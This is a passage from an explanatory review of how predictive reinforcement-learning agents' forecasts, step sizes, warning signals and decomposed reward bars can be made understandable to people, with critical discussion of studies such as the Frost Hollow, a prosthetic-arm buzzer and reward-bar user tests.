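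If every weight starts at zero, the first gust changes only the forecasts made just before a windy step, and each later cycle carries the change one step further back. An eligibility trace, which is a fading record of recently active features, speeds this up. Each time step updates the trace by zᵢ ← γλzᵢ + xᵢ, where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that helps set how fast the record fades. Using zᵢ instead of xᵢ to update the weights lets a single error correct several recent forecasts at once. In Butcher and colleagues' simulations, forecasts came close to the ideal return in fewer than 500 steps, or 50 gusts.

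### What a forecast is about, and why it has its value

*When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) separates question parameters, which determine what a prediction is about, from answer parameters, which determine how the agent learns it. The cumulant, policy and discount are question parameters, while the step size and the choice of features are answer parameters. To find out why a forecast has its current value, people have to look at the learned model instead. Kearney and colleagues consider this easy only when the model is a weighted sum of the agent's inputs.

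Imagine a robot arm that forecasts the load on its motor from two inputs, its speed and its closeness to a wall, each on a scale from 0 to 1. What the forecast is about is clear: motor load, added up over roughly the next ten steps, if the arm keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose the agent has learned this model:

V = 4 × speed + 6 × closeness

At a speed of 0.5 and a closeness of 0.2, the forecast is 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2. Anyone who can see the weights can tell that speed contributes more than closeness at this moment, and that the forecast would drop to 1.2 if the arm stopped.

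Now suppose a small neural network first combines the same inputs into two new features:

a = max(0, speed + closeness − 0.6)

b = max(0, speed − closeness)

V = 20a + 4b

With the same readings, a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, so the forecast is again 2.0 + 1.2 = 3.2. But the weights 20 and 4 no longer apply to quantities a person would name, and the effect of closeness now depends on the situation. At this speed, moving closer to the wall lowers the forecast while closeness is below 0.1 and raises it above 0.1. An engineer could discover this by trying many readings, but not by looking at the two weights.

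A weighted sum can also be unreadable because its features are unreadable. *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta* (Günther, Ady and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot arm that produces 108 sensor readings at a time. The software scattered 30,000 random points through the space of possible readings and treated the 960 points nearest to the current readings as active features. Each forecast is the sum of 960 weights, but each weight belongs to a random point in a 108-dimensional space, so listing the weights would not explain the forecast to the arm's user.

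Even readable weights explain only the forecast. If the arm always speeds up near walls, training could produce different weights for speed and closeness that fit the data just as well. The breakdown into 2.0 and 1.2 would accurately describe the calculation, but it would be weak evidence about what strains the motor. It also would not show whether the forecast affects what the arm does.

### Variance and experience

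A forecast of 5 might describe an outcome that is always 5, or one that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0 in the first case and 25 in the second. A partner deciding whether to rely on the forecast would want to know which case applies.

An agent can learn this by the same method as the forecast itself, as Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018) showed in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*. They proved that when the forecast is correct, the variance v of a situation *s* satisfies

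v(*s*) = E[δₜ² + γ²λ²v(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = *s*]

This has the form of a general value function whose cumulant is the squared temporal-difference error and whose discount is γ²λ². When λ is 1, v is the variance of the full return. The discount is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². If the agent is one uneventful step away from the outcome that is either 0 or 10, and γ is 0.9, its forecast is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the variance is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25.

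A variance estimate can mislead while the agent is still learning. An older method estimates the average of the squared return and subtracts the square of the forecast. In Sherstan and colleagues' simulations, its estimate fell well below zero when the agent learned the forecast faster than the average of the squared return. Variance can't be negative, so a partner watching that display would have seen a by-product of learning rather than the actual variance. The direct method's estimate approached the correct value smoothly, although errors in the forecast still affect it.

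A larger limitation is that variance reflects how much outcomes vary, not how much the agent has learned. Kearney and colleagues point out that an agent that checks only how certain its forecasts are can't distinguish a newly added forecast from a genuinely poor one. In *Introspective Agents*, Sherstan, White and colleagues (2016) therefore recommend using several measures of confidence together, including variance, the size of the error the agent expects to make, and how often it has been in a situation. The agent can learn the last of these as a general value function with a constant cumulant.

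One example is a robot in a grid of nine squares that forecasts the colour of the wall in each direction and can see a wall's colour only by driving into it. The upper wall keeps changing colour, and the robot tends to wander up and left. In the upper left corner, the robot has plenty of experience of both walls, but only its forecast for the left wall is reliable. In the lower right, it has too little experience for its forecasts to be reliable. More practice would improve its forecasts for the walls it rarely visits, but not for the one that keeps changing. A single confidence figure would not show users whether a forecast was unreliable because the robot lacked experience or because the wall kept changing.

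### Surprise

People usually notice their own predictions only when they fail. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, give the example of a walker who becomes aware of having expected firm ground when a foot slips. Unexpected demon error, which Adam White described in his 2015 doctoral thesis *Developing a Predictive Approach to Knowledge*, is a comparable signal for machines. ("Demon" is a nickname for a single forecast together with the process that learns it.) A standard form is

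surprise = |δ̄| / (√Var(δ) + ε)

where δ̄ is a running average of recent temporal-difference errors, Var(δ) is the variance of those errors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Random noise makes errors positive about as often as negative, so their average stays near zero. If a motor begins to jam, the errors start to run in one direction. Should they average 2 when their usual spread is 0.5, surprise is about 4.

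Kearney and colleagues say that this measure filters out both errors due to noise and errors the agent makes while learning. The formula filters out noise better than learning errors, because a new forecast that starts too low also produces errors in one direction. A partner should therefore pay little attention to surprise about a forecast the agent has just begun to learn.

A high surprise value shows that something has changed and which forecast failed, but not whether the change is in the surroundings or in the agent's own body. Surprise also fades as the forecast adapts. After a motor jams, for example, surprise may return to normal because the motor is working again or because the agent has learned to expect the jam.

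### Step sizes as a sign of relevance or damage

So far, one fixed step size has governed all the corrections. Temporal-difference incremental delta-bar-delta, or TIDBD, learns a separate step size for each feature. It writes each step size as αᵢ = e^βᵢ, which keeps it positive, and in a simplified form adjusts βᵢ by

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ

Here θ is a small constant and hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to that feature's weight. The product δxᵢ gives the direction of the latest correction. If it agrees with recent corrections, fewer and larger steps would have had the same effect, so the step size grows. If the corrections keep reversing, the step size shrinks. *TIDBD* (2018) reports that the learned step sizes can distinguish features relevant to a forecast from irrelevant ones.

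Günther and colleagues examined whether step sizes can also be used to detect damaged sensors. They recorded 30 minutes of data from their robot arm as it alternated between rest and movement, and had software forecast the readings of each of the 108 sensors. They then simulated faults by replacing the readings of the four elbow sensors. When they substituted heavy noise, the average step size for those four forecasts fell from 0.00065 to 0.00037, which makes sense because the noise left nothing to learn.

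When a sensor was stuck, the largest step size roughly doubled, from 0.00255 to 0.005. One would expect small step sizes again, because a stuck sensor's reading is nearly constant and offers little to learn. Günther and colleagues suggest that the slight remaining noise kept activating different random points, so the software had to keep learning the same value for new features.

Step sizes also rose in the forecasts for the 104 sensors that still worked. Someone watching the step sizes could tell that the arm had a fault but would struggle to locate it. They could interpret the direction of the change only if they knew how the software encoded its inputs. There were 3.24 million step sizes, so nobody could read them without a summary, and an engineer would have to decide what to include in it.

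A signal can be very useful inside a machine even when it is a poor explanation for the person wearing the machine. With the noisy elbow sensors, the error in the other 104 forecasts was less than 40% as large with learned step sizes as with fixed ones.

### Accurate forecasts that predict nothing

A partner cannot always avoid these difficulties by trusting the forecasts with the smallest errors, as Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) show in *What's a good prediction?*. They imagine a signal that switches on and off, and two forecasts of it. One rises shortly before the signal does. The other repeats the previous reading. The second has the lower total error in their example, but it is always late, so a collision warning that worked this way would come after the collision.

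They then built an example in the video game Minecraft. An agent in a walled pen learned to forecast whether it would touch something if it reached forward. Two versions made this same forecast, one using a detailed encoding of the agent's observations and the other using a single feature that was the same everywhere. The version with one feature looked better on a standard measure, which estimates how close a forecast is to the best its features allow. But it predicted touch only when the agent was already touching a wall.

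The agent also learned to forecast whether it would touch something after turning left or right, using the touch forecast as the cumulant (the signal being predicted). The versions built on the poor touch forecast predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned so that one was there, and a wall on the left even as the agent turned away from it. Their measured errors were only slightly higher.

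Kearney and colleagues propose looking at the learning process instead. Late in training, step sizes alone did not separate the two touch forecasts, but each weight's size divided by its step size, |w|/α, did. A useful feature should end up with a large weight that no longer needs much correction. This result supports their view that an agent's internal signals can reveal faults that its errors do not. The evidence comes only from forecasts that the researchers deliberately made good or bad, in a room simple enough for them to check the truth.

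When Butcher and colleagues gave an agent in the Frost Hollow only one constant feature, its forecasts ran backwards. The forecast that should have risen as the wind approached fell, and the countdown went up. With a suitable step size, the agent could still turn these forecasts into on-off signals that helped a second agent about as much as signals from properly learned forecasts, so the second agent's score would not have revealed the problem.

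This weakens the idea that a person can tell what a forecast is about from its question parameters. The parameters specify what the forecast is supposed to track, but someone still has to check that it does.

### When the agent writes its own questions

In their 2022 article, Kearney and colleagues make the stronger claim that the cumulant, discount and policy are "inherently interpretable". This is reasonable for the robot arm with the shoulder buzzer, since people have a name for motor load. The policy is harder to interpret. Many forecasts depend on the agent continuing to behave as it does now, and nobody can fully describe that behaviour if a large neural network controls it. The policy also changes as the agent learns.

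The claim still holds for forecasts about other forecasts, though less directly. A person can read the Minecraft agent's left-turn forecast as "if I turned left, would I expect to be able to touch something?" Each added layer makes the sentence longer, but every part can still be traced to a sensor that someone named.

The claim is much harder to defend when the agent chooses the cumulant. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues (2019) trained two neural networks together. The answer network learns forecasts and chooses the agent's actions. The question network takes in the observations that follow and outputs the cumulants for those forecasts and, in Atari video games, their discounts. After several rounds of learning, the software measures how well the agent is doing at its main task and adjusts the question network so that answering its questions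 will help more with that task. The standard setting was 128 questions.

In one set of experiments, the agent built its internal representation of the game entirely by learning to answer these questions. On three Atari games, it eventually played about as well as a strong conventional agent. Agents given hand-written questions instead learned almost nothing. One hand-written set, which anyone can understand, asked how much the brightness would change in each square of the screen.

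The advantage was smaller when agents could also learn directly from the main task. Veeriah and colleagues examined the ten of 57 games where the brightness questions had helped most. Agents using the invented questions did much better than the conventional agent in six of these games, slightly better in two and worse in two.

The question network now defines the cumulant, so a person who asks what forecast number 37 is about gets a long calculation on future screens instead of the name of a sensor. The forecast is "inherently interpretable" only in the sense that an engineer can inspect that calculation. The 2022 article cites this same work as an example of how agents can add predictions without human prompting, but adding them this way also removes the named sensor that made the parameters readable.

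The invented forecasts also affect the agent's behaviour only indirectly. They shape the representation during training, and the policy then acts on that representation without using the forecasts themselves. Displaying forecast 37 would therefore not show a person what led to a particular move. An agent that chose predictions for their usefulness in decisions, along the lines of Kearney's 2023 thesis, could make its forecasts a direct cause of its actions, but a person would still have to find out what they were about.

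A researcher could try to label an invented cumulant by collecting the moments when it is highest and looking for what they have in common. If an enemy was about to appear in all of them, "enemy approaching" would be a sensible first guess. That label could be wrong in the same way as the one on the "sentiment neuron", so the researcher would need to check it on new screens, including some where the cumulant is high and no enemy is near.

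## Turning predictions into vibration and sound

One of the simplest ways to let people perceive an agent's forecast is to switch on a buzzer or play a sound whenever the forecast passes a set value. Kearney and colleagues offer evidence about people for their 2022 claim, and much of it comes from devices that work roughly like this.

### From a forecast to a buzz

In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, dogs learned that a bell came before food and began to salivate when they heard it. They did not have to learn how to salivate. In Pavlovian signalling, the agent likewise learns its forecast, but a fixed rule turns the forecast into a token, so the agent does not learn what to send or when sending it would help.

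In the Frost Hollow, a simulated clearing where a cold wind blows for 2 steps in every 10, Butcher and colleagues switched the token on whenever the rising forecast was above 2.05. Five steps before the wind, a perfectly trained forecast is 1.91, so the token is off. One step later, the forecast is 2.13 and the token comes on. It stays on until the second step of wind, when the forecast drops to 1.26.

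The best threshold depends on how much warning the partner needs. In this version of the game, the sunbeam is three steps from shelter. A threshold of 2.5 would switch the token on only two steps before the wind, which is too late. A threshold of 1.8 would switch it on five steps before, so a player who left at once would lose time in the sun. For the countdown forecast, Butcher and colleagues reversed the rule and switched the token on when the forecast was 3 or less.

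The token leaves out much of the forecast. Every value above 2.05 produces the same buzz, so a partner who notices only that the buzzer is on can't tell a wind four steps away from one that is about to arrive. But if the wind is regular, the buzz always starts four steps ahead, so a partner who notices when it starts can count the steps until the wind arrives.

Engineers could instead design the whole signal by hand, for example with a timer that buzzes every ten steps, but the timer would be wrong as soon as the interval between winds changed. Letting both partners learn what to send and how to respond is more flexible, but it is difficult and takes a lot of experience. Butcher and colleagues present Pavlovian signalling as a stepping stone between the two, because the forecast adapts while the rule stays the same.

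### What the token means at each end

Pilarski and colleagues explain in their full report on the Frost Hollow that what the token means to the agent sending it depends on the cumulant, the discount, the policy and the threshold. With the values above, "on" means that the discounted total of future wind will average more than 2.05 if the agent keeps behaving as it does now.

Pilarski and colleagues tried two kinds of machine receiver. They programmed the first to head for shelter when the token was on and for the sunbeam when it was off, so the token's meaning was built in. The second had no such rule and learned from reward what to do in each combination of position, heat, wind and token. For the second receiver, "on" and "off" were just two different inputs, so it would have learned equally well if the programmers had swapped them.

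A buzz already suggests to people that something needs attention, as Parker and colleagues noted about vibrating phones, so a device that buzzed when all was well and fell silent before a collision would probably confuse its user at first. But a person who feels a new device buzz for the first time still has to find out whether to stop, hurry or do nothing.

The token's meaning also changes while the agent is learning, even though the rule is fixed. In Pilarski and colleagues' simulations, all the forecasts started at zero, which put both the rising forecast and the countdown below their thresholds. For the rising forecast, this keeps the token off, so the receiver might think no wind is coming. For the countdown, it turns the token on, so the receiver might run for shelter. In both cases, the agent has not learned anything yet. With a regular wind, the rising forecast produced consistent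 tokens after about 200 steps. The countdown kept its token on for roughly the first 100 steps and was reliable by about 500.

### A buzz before the wall

The robot arm study tested this kind of signal on five able-bodied people. Parker and colleagues fixed the arm to a mannequin and let participants move only its shoulder joint, inside a box 27 centimetres wide. The arm always moved at the same speed, so participants could decide only when to start, stop and turn back. Each of them did four five-minute tasks:

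1. Practice: they pushed the arm hard against each wall in turn. The buzzer came on when the motor load passed 650, on a scale that ended at 1,024. Meanwhile, the software learned its forecast.
2. No feedback: now blindfolded, they tried to bring the arm close to each wall in turn without hitting it too hard.
3. Reactive feedback: they did the same, but the buzzer came on when the load passed 420.
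4. Predictive feedback: they did the same, but the buzzer came on when the forecast of the load passed 900.

The average load was lower with the predictive buzz than with the reactive one (p = 0.038) or with no buzz (p = 0.031). The load did not differ significantly between the reactive buzz and no buzz. This is plausible, because that buzz came only when the arm was already pressing against a wall, and participants still needed time to feel it and move their thumb. With the predictive buzz, the arm spent more time in the middle of the box and less at the edges. Parker and colleagues saw participants bring the arm into light contact with both sides, rather than reduce the load by staying well away from the walls, which would have missed the point of the task.

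The order of the tasks is a weakness. Parker and colleagues call the predictive task "the final task", and they do not describe varying the order between participants. By then, everyone had steered the arm for 15 minutes, including ten minutes blindfolded, and had twice felt the buzzer respond to a wall. Because the arm's speed never changed, they could also have learned how long it took to cross the box. If practice explained the whole result, the load should probably also have fallen between the second and third tasks. It did fall on average, but not significantly, and five people are too few to tell a small practice effect from none. Giving half the participants the predictive task before the reactive one would have helped separate the effect of practice from the effect of prediction.

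The two thresholds also differed, with the reactive one at 50.7% of the highest load in the trials and the predictive one at 23.3% of the highest forecast. The real gap is larger, because a forecast adds up many readings. With the study's discount of 0.92, a steady load of 72 would be enough to produce a forecast of 900. The predictive warning was therefore more sensitive as well as earlier.

Parker and colleagues set the reactive threshold as low as they could without the buzzer going off during ordinary movement, when the load readings are noisy. A forecast averages out that noise, so they could make the predictive buzzer more sensitive without causing false alarms. Some of the extra sensitivity is therefore a real advantage of forecasting, but the experiment can't show how much it contributed compared with the earlier timing.

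The machine-learned prediction behind the buzz was also simple. It depended only on which of 32 positions the shoulder joint was in and whether the joint was moving clockwise, moving anticlockwise or standing still. The researchers switched learning off after the practice task, so in the final task the buzzer must have come on at the same few positions every time. An engineer who had measured the box could have produced the same buzz with a position switch near each wall. Learning makes that measurement unnecessary, which would matter for a prosthesis that its owner takes everywhere. But this experiment mainly showed that an early buzz is better than a late one.

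If learning had continued, successful warnings might eventually have caused the buzzer to stop. The software forecasts the load to expect if the user keeps behaving as they do now. Each time the buzz helps someone avoid a wall, the software records a visit with little load, so the forecast falls. Parker and colleagues describe this as the system forgetting that the workspace is there. They suggest off-policy learning, in which an agent learns what would happen under one way of behaving while the person behaves in another.

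This shows how much the buzz's meaning depends on the policy. The software learned its forecast while people were deliberately ramming the walls. In the final task, the buzz therefore indicated the load that would follow if they kept ramming the walls, which they had just been told not to do. The forecast was useful as a warning because it didn't match what they would do next.

### Sounds for ripe fruit

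A warning about a wall is hard to misuse because the right response is nearly always to stop. *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a signal that prompted a person to act. The only participant, one of the paper's authors, stood on a virtual platform surrounded by six coloured balls representing fruit. Each fruit changed colour as it ripened, and the points for picking it rose and fell with its ripeness, sometimes dropping below zero. The link between colour and points changed in every trial, so the participant had to relearn it each time.

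At intervals, the scene went dark for about 20 seconds, and the participant could see the shape of the fruit but not its colour. A software partner, the "copilot", could still detect the colours. The participant picked a fruit by touching it with the right hand. Touching it with the left hand earned no points but taught the copilot what that colour was worth. Each of the six fruits had its own sound, which the copilot could play.

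The participant did three trials of three minutes in each of three conditions, always in this order:

- No copilot.
- Pavlovian copilot: it played a fruit's sound whenever it predicted that picking the fruit would earn points.
- Adaptive copilot: it learned whether to play a sound from the points that the participant gained or lost afterwards.

With either copilot, the participant foraged more in the dark. Pilarski and colleagues also report that learning to interpret the sounds appeared to cause multiple mistakes, especially at night and at less familiar fruit locations. They base their case for a benefit on the participant's score excluding all losses. On that measure, they suggest that working with the adaptive copilot could "potentially" become effective once both partners had learned what to do.

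Kearney and colleagues write in their 2022 article that people were able "to perform better in a foraging task" when sounds conveyed the machine's predictions. This claim is stronger than the original paper's, and it refers to "humans" when the only participant was a co-author. It would be more accurate to say that the sounds led one person to be more active and make more errors, and that the researchers saw promise in the change. The fixed order also makes the result harder to interpret, because the participant had more practice by the time each copilot was introduced.

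A correct prediction could still lead to a bad pick. A sound meant that a fruit was worth picking at that moment, but the participant had to recognise the sound, find the fruit in the dark and reach it while it went on ripening. The copilot's estimate did not account for how long this would take. Pilarski and colleagues conclude that adding cues gradually, as the adaptive copilot did, probably suits people better than playing a sound for every positive prediction.

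### One person and two clocks in the Frost Hollow

In *Assessing Human Interaction in Virtual Reality With Continually Learning Prediction Agents*, Brenneis, Butcher and colleagues (2021) put a person in the Frost Hollow. The pandemic prevented them from recruiting outsiders, so their only participant was a 40-year-old member of the research team. He did ten sessions of nine five-minute trials over a month. The researchers hid the order of the conditions from him, and other team members analysed the data.

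He had to stand in the sunbeam for about 27 seconds in total to earn a point. The wind came roughly every 20 seconds, so he had to step out of the way and come back at least once before he had enough heat. One hand-held controller vibrated during the wind, and the other vibrated when the agent predicted wind. The game hid his heat level until it was nearly full and played distracting birdsong and wind noises at irregular times, which made it harder to count in his head.

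In each session, he did three trials without an agent and three with each of two agents. Both agents started learning from scratch in every trial. They differed only in how they divided up the time since the last gust. One used equal slots of half a second. The other used slots that grew wider as time passed, so only a few covered the period around the next gust. This made its forecast less precise, but it learned faster because each slot was active for longer. With a regular wind, it gave useful warnings after the second gust, while the agent with equal slots needed six or seven gusts. A trial had only about 15 gusts, so the slower agent was of little help for almost half of it.

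The wind came at regular intervals in some trials, at gradually drifting intervals in others and at random intervals in the rest. The results depended on the measure:

| Wind | Points earned | Time caught in the wind | Time in the sunbeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | No significant difference | Less with either agent than with none | No significant difference |
| Drifting | No significant difference | No significant difference | Less with the faster-learning agent than with the slower one |
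| Random | No significant difference | Less with the faster-learning agent than with the slower one or none | Less with the faster-learning agent than with the slower one or none |

When the wind was random, the faster-learning agent's warnings made the participant more cautious. The wind hit him less often, but he also spent less time gathering heat. His score stayed about the same, so the warnings did little to help him earn points, which was the aim of the game.

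The results were much clearer when a machine played. In the standard simulated version, the learning player earned nothing without warnings. With a partner that had learned to predict the wind, it earned points in nearly every set-up that Pilarski and colleagues tried. In the best cases it did about as well as with an "oracle", a partner to which they gave the exact time of the next gust.

Much of this contrast may come from what each player could do alone. The machine player's inputs were its position, its heat, whether the wind was blowing and, when it had a partner, the token. It kept no record of when the last gust had ended, whereas the human participant could count the time since then and often did. Warnings help most when a partner can't get the same information elsewhere, so a person would probably gain less from them than the machine player did.

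Even a machine player can score lower with perfect warnings than with none. In an easier version of the game, a player needed only 4 units of heat and gained half a unit per step, so it could earn points by standing still and collecting enough heat in the eight calm steps between gusts. In this version, players with the oracle scored lower than players with no partner. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the players with the oracle had to learn to ignore the token, which is harder than never receiving it.

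The machine player also learned far more slowly than its partner, taking about 600 episodes of 1,000 steps to approach its final score, while the partner needed fewer than 500 steps. Some of that time went into learning the game itself. Still, how quickly one agent learns to produce a signal doesn't predict how quickly another will learn to use it.

With a regular wind, the machine player did better when its partner used equal time slots, which gave more consistent tokens. The human participant relied more on the agent with widening slots, whose rougher forecasts gave useful warnings sooner and further ahead. The person had only five minutes with the agent before it started learning again from scratch, whereas the machine player had thousands of episodes to benefit from precision.

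### What the participant did with the buzz

The participant's written notes show that he used the signal in more varied ways than his scores indicate. With the faster-learning agent, he nearly always waited for the buzz before leaving the sunbeam. With the slower agent and a regular wind, he left before the buzz and relied on his own counting. The wind still caught him less often than when he had no agent. His notes suggest this was because, when the buzz came too late to act on, he used it as a "checksum" for his count.

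He also used it to take risks. Sometimes he felt the buzz, saw that his heat was almost full and stayed to collect the point before the wind arrived. He called this racing. He collected 14 points between a buzz and the following gust, 13 of them with the faster-learning agent.

The participant might have raced less often with the slower-learning agent only because it gave him less chance to. Brenneis and colleagues consider trust as an explanation, but they also caution that the faster-learning agent reliably buzzed earlier than necessary, which left time to race, while the slower one seldom did. The participant needed at least 0.89 seconds to get clear of the wind, not counting his reaction time. In virtual reality, the agents buzzed when their forecast passed 10, which a perfectly learned forecast would do about 1.8 seconds before the gust. That leaves less than a second to collect a point.

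The races are better evidence of what the buzz meant to him. Leaving at once would fit either of Lewis's two readings, a report or a command. But he stayed on purpose because he knew roughly how long he had left, which means he was treating the buzz as a report. He also wrote that he watched how the gap between buzz and gust changed, and used the agent's timing to work out whether the wind was regular, drifting or random. He understood the token well enough to use it in ways the designers had not intended.

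But he already knew in expert detail how both agents learned and what their forecasts were about, so he knew what the token meant before the first session. An outsider would have to learn the game, the meaning of the buzz and the agent's behavior all at once, while the agent was also learning. Brenneis and colleagues expect this to affect trust but decline to predict how.

Judging by the notes, the participant's trust in an agent depended most on his early experience with it. He trusted an agent when it learned fast and gave correct warnings near the start of a trial. Once he trusted it, he could let his mind wander, and he sometimes panicked briefly when he realized he had forgotten to count. He also thought he handed the timing over to the agent too early. After the second session, he sighed at the prospect of eight more. Perhaps boredom, as well as the agent's record, made him willing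 to rely on it.

That possibility matters for any device that keeps learning, because if people decide how far to rely on it in the first few minutes, they do so when its forecasts are at their worst. They might rely more on an agent that is quickly right and then stays mediocre than on one that starts badly and becomes excellent. Brenneis and colleagues propose measuring trust by how long future participants spend on an optional second task that demands concentration. They also recommend comparing agents that learn during the trial with one trained beforehand. Their own evidence comes from notes that one expert wrote after whole sessions, so it doesn't reliably show which agent he was describing.

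### Warnings and decisions

In the arm and Frost Hollow studies, the machine made a forecast about the world and used it only to switch on a buzzer. Like a car's fuel lamp, the buzzer can pass the tests of tracking and decoding without explaining a decision. These experiments therefore test whether a machine's forecast can serve as a useful warning. The results tentatively suggest that it can for motor load, but they are mixed for the wind.

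The Frost Hollow participant learned about the agent as well as the wind, including when to expect the agent's buzz and how far he could rely on it. He understood the agent in a narrow sense, as a warning device, much as someone might know that their smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast.

The foraging study came a little closer. The adaptive copilot's prediction of the points influenced whether it played a sound, but the participant heard only the result of that choice, not the prediction. Silence could mean that the copilot predicted the fruit would lose points, or that it predicted a gain but had learned that playing a sound at that level of prediction tended to lead to a bad pick.

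The best candidate for a real explanation is work on a prosthetic arm that acts partly by itself. A powered arm usually has more joints than its user has ways of controlling them, so the user has to keep switching between joints. *Machine Learning and Unlearning to Autonomously Switch Between the Functions of a Myoelectric Arm* (Ann Edwards, Jacqueline Hebert and Patrick Pilarski, 2016) describes an arm that learns to switch by itself. ("Myoelectric" means controlled by electrical signals from the user's muscles.) The arm uses its predictions to make a decision that the user did not make, so a user whose control suddenly switches from the elbow to the hand has good reason to ask why.

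Kearney and colleagues rely heavily on this work. They write that participants consistently expressed a lack of trust when they could not see the predictions behind a machine's decisions. When the machine showed its predictions "in their raw form", participants could understand them and use them to make good decisions. They add that people needed this information to time their actions well with the arm's.

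The Frost Hollow papers describe vibration, although "raw form" suggests numbers or a graph on a screen. Butcher and colleagues refer to "scalar vibratory tokens", and Pilarski and colleagues describe thresholds for the token's lowest and highest values. Both descriptions would fit a vibration that grew stronger as the prediction rose, between a lower and an upper limit. That would be rawer than an on-off buzz, because users could feel a switch becoming more likely. But engineers would still have scaled the signal and cut it off at both ends, and it would not show that people can make sense of the numbers themselves.

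Even on that reading, there is little evidence of explanation, because none of these later accounts describes a separate test of what users understood. The arm would suit such a test well. Researchers could stop it at unexpected moments and ask users whether it was about to switch, and to which joint, with the vibration on for only half of the trials. They could then raise the prediction artificially while the arm was doing something else. If the arm switched and users who felt the vibration had expected it to, the vibration would have given them information about the machine's decision as well as about the task.

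## Showing values and confidence as numbers and charts

Suppose a screen beside a cleaning robot shows "Q = 3.7". A Q-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), is an agent's estimate of the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. Even if this number determines what the robot does next, most people would learn almost nothing from it.

One problem is that a Q-value has no unit that people know. It adds up rewards whose size an engineer chose. If she had made every reward ten times larger, the best action would be the same, but a 3.7 on the screen would become 37. Even the sign can mislead. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has to reach a green square on an island. Its Q-value for going east was −0.411, yet going east gave it a 65.6% chance of reaching the square.

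The number also means little without a comparison. A value of 3.7 shows a strong preference if the robot's other options are worth 1.0, but only a slight one if they are worth 3.6. Showing the values of all the actions partly solves this, though people still can't tell whether a gap of 0.1 matters.

The cause is also missing here, as it was for the robot that turned left because 4.1 was higher than 2.7. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, addresses this by splitting the total into parts.

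### Splitting a value into named parts

Programmers often build a reward from several sources and add them up before the agent receives it. For the video game Dota 2, one such reward combined more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Reward decomposition keeps the sources separate. The agent learns one forecast for each source *c*, and its Q-value is their sum:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q_c(*s*, *a*)

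Each part is a general value function whose cumulant is one kind of reward, and a screen can show it as a bar. Imagine an agent in a war game that has to choose between attacking and retreating:

| Action | Damage to the enemy | Own losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30 | −45 | −15 |
| Retreat | 5 | −10 | −5 |

The totals show only that retreating wins by 10. The parts show that it avoids 35 in losses and gives up 25 in damage, which answers the question "why did you retreat rather than attack?" They also show what would have changed the decision. With the same expected losses, the agent would have attacked if it had expected to do more than 40 in damage.

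Only the labels are in human terms. A value of −45 for losses is a forecast of penalties whose size a designer chose, not a count of 45 soldiers. The designer also decided how much losses count relative to damage, and a user might find that weighting appalling. The chart shows the trade-off the agent made, but not why it values losses and damage as it does.

With ten or more bars, people need help to find the ones that matter. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose retreating, compared with attacking, gains 35 from lower losses, 8 from repairs and 4 from saved ammunition, but gives up 25 in damage dealt and 3 in territory. The disadvantages add up to 28. Lower losses are enough to outweigh them, so the display can leave out repairs and ammunition. It would also show the reduction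 in damage dealt, because that is the largest disadvantage.

### Bars that forecast the wrong future

How much people can trust the bars depends on how the agent learned the values they show. One method, called HRA, trains each part as if it were the agent's only goal. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where taking the treasure ended the game. When the agent reached the square below the treasure, it kept moving into a wall until time ran out.

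The bars showed why the agent drove into the wall. For that move, the treasure forecast was based on the agent going on to take the treasure, and the gold forecast was based on it going on to collect gold. Their sum was higher than the value of taking the treasure at once. But the agent faced the same choice on the next step, drove into the wall again and collected neither. The forecasts did cause the behaviour, because the agent chose its action by their sum, but they were false.

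Another method, decomposed SARSA, learns what follows from the agent's behaviour during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. The bars therefore include accidents that stop when training ends. Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a variant that finds the best overall action at each step and updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take it. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent keeps its estimates in a table, but for neural networks they offer experiments and no proof.

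### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Each time, the agent's tank had to attack one of four objects, and the participants predicted which before seeing its choice. One group saw reward bars, and another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a control group saw neither.

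At the end, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against four basic facts, such as that the agent tried to maximise its score. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also found a significant difference between everyone who had seen the bars and everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

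People noticed different things depending on what they saw. Of the 46 who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps.

Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed what the researchers call the agent's "paranoia". Its bars showed large expected penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues had trained the agent with a form of decomposed SARSA, and it had sometimes fired on friends at random while exploring. Once trained, it apparently never did so if it had an alternative. These participants had read the bars correctly and found a flaw in the agent's estimates that they could hardly have seen in its behaviour. But anyone who took the bars as a forecast of what the agent would do next would have been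 wrong.

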